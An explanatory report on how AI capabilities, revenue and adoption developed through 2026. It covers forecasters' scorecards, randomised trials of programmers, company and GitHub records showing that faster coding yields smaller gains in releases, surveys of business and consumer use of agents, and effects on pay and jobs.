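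In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra scored all ten tasks as of 13 August. Mathematics was furthest ahead. Several AI systems had earned perfect scores at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, and agents had settled more than a dozen open research questions. Her harder mathematics task was to write a paper fit for a top journal. She judged it done in spirit, because the mathematics was good enough even if the agents couldn't yet explain it well. Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

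Logistics was only roughly on track. Cotra marked the party "unclear". Every component seemed to be in place, but she knew of no documented case, and she suspected that an agent might manage it only with more setup and computation than anybody wants to devote to a child's party. That would be a small example of the slow, expensive agent she had described to Narayanan. Agents were not close to handling the wedding. She thought weak reliability and judgment would cause serious trouble in a project of that size.

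The wedding-planning result is the more useful one. Cotra noted a clear commercial incentive to automate wedding planning, which makes it harder to blame a lack of interest from developers. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had since given ordinary subscribers access to an agent that can send email and make purchases, but the launch doesn't show that the agent can run a wedding. Cotra also admits that she chose easily specified tasks, which tend to favour AI. A lot of ordinary work is probably more like planning a wedding than solving an Olympiad problem.

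In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance to near-full automation of AI research by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its rate of progress. This was one of her less likely forecasts, and the development that would make back-loading most severe. She was not persuaded that the summer's fast milestones meant she should automatically raise that figure.

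### What revenue can and can't show

Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, scored a wider group of forecasters in October 2026 and found that nearly all had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI most. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that figure by July. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of unusually fast AI progress, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion in September 2026, well under Anthropic's actual $65 billion. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd may have been too, as his median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion by December. He and Cotra made a similar mistake in forecasting capabilities, each choosing numbers between the old trend and the faster recent one.

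But Todd also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he reports that there haven't been any. The two results are compatible because a hundred billion dollars a year is a huge sum for two companies but only about 0.1% of world output.

Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI worth paying for, or at least worth trying, but it doesn't measure how much they gain from it. A programmer may get far more from a subscription than it costs, and a company may pay for a trial that never changes how it works. Annualized figures are also higher than what a growing business has earned. The three companies' revenue for all of 2025 was close to $17 billion, compared with the annualized $30.5 billion.

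The choice of what to count matters even more. Dubach (2026), in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, found that published figures differ roughly fortyfold, from $37 billion for American companies' spending on generative AI to $1.478 trillion for a worldwide AI market. Some totals count the same money twice, as when a software company pays for access to a model and charges customers for a product built on it. Cotra's question avoids most of this by adding up the revenue of only three model developers, but it leaves out Google and whatever other companies earn from the systems they build around the models.

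Revenue can also boom while most people get little use from AI. In her review comment, Cotra thought agents were far more useful to programmers than to everyone else. Heavy spending in that one profession could raise total revenue substantially before agents are planning people's weddings. Revenue figures also leave out the use that worried her most in 2025, AI companies using their own agents for research, because no customer pays for it.

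## Trials, company records and surveys: what adoption has changed

Researchers have also measured the work itself, because revenue doesn't measure what customers gain from AI. Many of them study programmers, who took up AI agents early and leave dated records of nearly everything they do. Researchers can run randomised trials on single tasks but not on whole economies, so the evidence is less exact for companies than for tasks, and least exact for economies.

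### Randomised trials with programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's best-known trial, in which 16 developers did 246 tasks on mature open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers decided at random whether a developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and two Claude models. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

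Because of the randomisation, the slowdown can't be a result of developers saving AI for harder tasks. But the confidence interval is wide, from 2% to 39% longer, and the result applies to people who knew their code very well and had only moderate experience with AI. The gap between what developers believed and what the researchers measured may now matter more than the slowdown, since most surveys of AI's benefits ask people how much it has helped them.

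METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for pay. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some participants worked on something else while an agent ran, so their hours were hard to count. METR calls the results "very weak evidence" about the size of any speed-up.

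Programmers' estimates of how much AI helps them have meanwhile become very high. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that technical workers reported a median threefold increase in speed with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier gap between believed and measured effects, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group.

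### From more code to finished software

Company records can track what happens to the extra code, which a trial lasting a few months can't, but they lack randomisation. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues usually review before merging it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the records of 802 developers there. Among the 564 with enough activity to analyse, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and the company reached its target in the tenth month.

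Some of that increase might have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first used the tools, and most of the gain came over months of further use. The size of the effect is uncertain, because two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI put the average gain at about 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

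The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that they later reverted stayed flat. But the company now had 3.1 times as many pull requests and only 1.5 times as many reviewers, and it coped mainly by giving reviews to AI. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and wrote comments on 21%, down from 39%.

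A flat revert rate is weak evidence that quality held up, because developers only revert faults they notice. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes less reassuring data from Faros AI, which collects engineering records from other companies. Among 22,000 developers, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output. He and colleagues also regard their company as an unusually favourable case, because it did not limit spending on AI tools. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times.

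In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used records of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub to trace what happened to the extra code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They estimated the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

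| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A gain can shrink like this when coding is only part of the work. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, 36 of them on coding. If coding becomes 2.8 times faster, those 36 hours fall to about 13. The other 64 hours don't change, so the release takes about 77 hours and the whole process is only about 1.3 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the process would be less than 1.6 times faster.

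This is an illustration, not Demirer and colleagues' model. In theirs, each stage of production combines AI's output with human effort, and they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. That number measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, they are needed in fixed proportions, and replacement gets easier as the number rises. For one stage that weights code and effort equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives this formula:

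Output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and effort both start at 1, output is 1. If the amount of code then grows without limit while effort stays at 1, the code term shrinks toward zero and output rises only to about 1.26.

More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in two of the marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of them. Either the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet, and the data can't show which. The data also leave out software that companies build for themselves, which could be a serious omission. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 32% of respondents'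 organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with coding agents.

### How many firms and consumers use AI

Estimates of how many businesses use AI range from a quarter to more than two thirds, depending on whom researchers ask and what they count as use. The US Census Bureau surveys employers every two weeks. The share that had recently used AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% by 1 November 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which compiles the results.

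The Bureau changed its question twice, so comparisons over longer periods are unreliable. Until November 2025 it asked about AI use in producing goods or services, then about use in any business function. Measured use jumped from about 10% to 18% as a result (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In October 2026, an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The figure was 24.6% just before that change, and the new wording doesn't seem to have mattered much.

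Big companies are more likely to use AI. About 41% of firms with at least 250 employees use it, according to Willison's averages of the Census figures. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that around the end of 2025 the 18% of firms using AI employed 32% of workers. Workers may also use AI without their firm reporting it. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) cites a survey from about the same time in which 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses pay for AI, but this figure seems to come from customers of Ramp, a company-card provider, who may not be typical.

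None of these percentages measures how much a firm uses AI. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

Many companies are still testing agents. In McKinsey's survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Another 33% were piloting or experimenting, and 27% weren't using agents. Among respondents from smaller organisations, only 22% said they were scaling agents, about the same as the year before. These figures are self-reported, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. They are still more informative than a single adoption rate because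 they separate trials from wider use.

Consumer agents have spread faster. On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an agent that can shop, send emails and plan trips (Bell, 2026, *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half (CNA, 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that about a quarter of the people who had created a Muse used it every day (Сизов, 2026, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*).

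OpenAI's rival assistants, Dots, were at first available to individuals only on its Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that one reason was how much computation they needed. In December OpenAI extended them to its cheaper Plus plan, which it credited to improvements in efficiency. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of what Dots can do, such as noticing that a television's price has dropped since the user bought it and starting a refund request. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that users must approve purchases.

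So cost delayed wider access to Dots by only about two months, which fits Narayanan's expectation that such barriers wouldn't last. Muse appeared at least 20 months after agents passed the coding level at which Cotra had expected such an assistant. That gap measures deployment lag only roughly, because it is unclear when models first became reliable enough for the job. Sign-ups also don't measure how often Muse or Dots get an errand right.

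### Productivity, pay and jobs

In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three. Companies may be better at predicting whether they will use AI than what it will do for them. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis in which firms' recent forecasts of their own AI use were fairly accurate, but the reasons early adopters gave for using it didn't consistently match what later happened in their industries.

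McKinsey's respondents also reported gains for themselves more often than for their companies. Eighty per cent said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed to their organisation's operating profit. The profit figure had barely changed in a year, even though large companies had considerably expanded their use of agents. The METR trial is a reason to distrust the 80%, and many respondents may not know how much AI contributed to their company's profits.

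American firms report that AI has had almost no net effect on jobs. Tabarrok cites Census Bureau results for the winter of 2025–26, in which 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their total employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. The answers were much the same two years earlier. These percentages are shares of firms rather than workers, so a large employer's cuts count no more than a small shop's new hire.

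Administrative records let researchers study AI's effect on pay without relying on workers' own estimates. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records of their earnings and hours. They compared workers before and after chatbots arrived, and to help isolate the effect, they also compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with those whose employers didn't. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time. However, the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before agents were very useful, and pay can take years to reflect higher productivity.

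AI could also affect people whom companies don't hire, and an average across existing workers may miss this. Using records from ADP, a large American payroll company, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other groups, even after accounting for how each firm was doing. Critics doubt that AI was the cause, because the decline began around late 2022, when interest rates were rising and technology companies were cutting back. In *AI and Jobs*, Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) found no sign in national data that unemployment had risen faster among the most exposed workers. Both findings could be true if AI has mostly affected entry-level hiring, but the payroll records alone don't establish that.

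### Why the gains shrink

Records of software development strongly support the explanation that later stages, such as review and testing, limit the gains from faster coding. Demirer and colleagues found smaller effects at each successive stage, and He and colleagues found that the load on reviewers doubled. But human review wasn't a fixed limit, because the company let AI do more of it. Other companies can do the same only to the extent that they can trust code no person has read. The later stages would limit these gains much less if models made fewer mistakes.

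This argument is close to Dwarkesh Patel's view that models still lack abilities that ordinary workers have. His main example is learning on the job. An employee becomes useful over months by picking up context and noticing their own failures, whereas a model starts each session with little more than its notes. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. A study by He and colleagues offers some support. AI adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the estimate wasn't statistically significant. Old code often depends on unwritten knowledge, but the newer repositories also use more modern programming tools, so age may not be the whole reason.

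If missing abilities are causing the delay, better AI should help even before companies reorganise. Demirer and colleagues' figures give some support for this. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and all three kinds of tool together raised them by 30%. Their estimates are also consistent with autocomplete helping only to write code, while agents help at later stages too. But releases rose about a sixth as much as commits with all three tools, a smaller share than with autocomplete alone, where they rose about a quarter as much.

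Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) put more weight on reorganisation in *The Productivity J-Curve*. Suppose a firm moves 10 of its 100 employees from serving customers to redesigning its work around AI. Sales fall while the wage bill stays the same, so measured productivity drops, even though the ten are building something valuable that the statistics mostly leave out. Later the firm sells more with the same staff, and measured productivity rises too fast because the statistics left out the earlier investment. Plotted over time, measured productivity looks like a J. *The Productivity J-Curve* estimates that counting such investment associated with computer hardware and software would raise the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%.

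Several findings fit this account. He and colleagues found that developers at the company they studied gained most after months of use, and they compare this pattern to the slow payoff from office computers between the 1970s and 1990s. METR's returning developers went from a measured slowdown to a probable speed-up. McKinsey's most successful adopters were also more likely to redesign their workflows, though successful companies may simply have more money and talent for doing so. But models improved over the same months. He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of practice from that of better models by looking for jumps after three model releases, but found an equally large jump at a date when no model came out. They concluded that their data couldn't separate the two.

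Poor measurement probably hides some gains. METR's trial misses the developers and tasks that benefit most, and Demirer and colleagues can't see software that stays inside a company. But other measurement errors exaggerate the gains, since people overestimate how much AI speeds them up and a count of pull requests can rise without any benefit to customers. Measurement doesn't seem to explain the whole shortfall, at least for consumer software, because Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose but their use did not.
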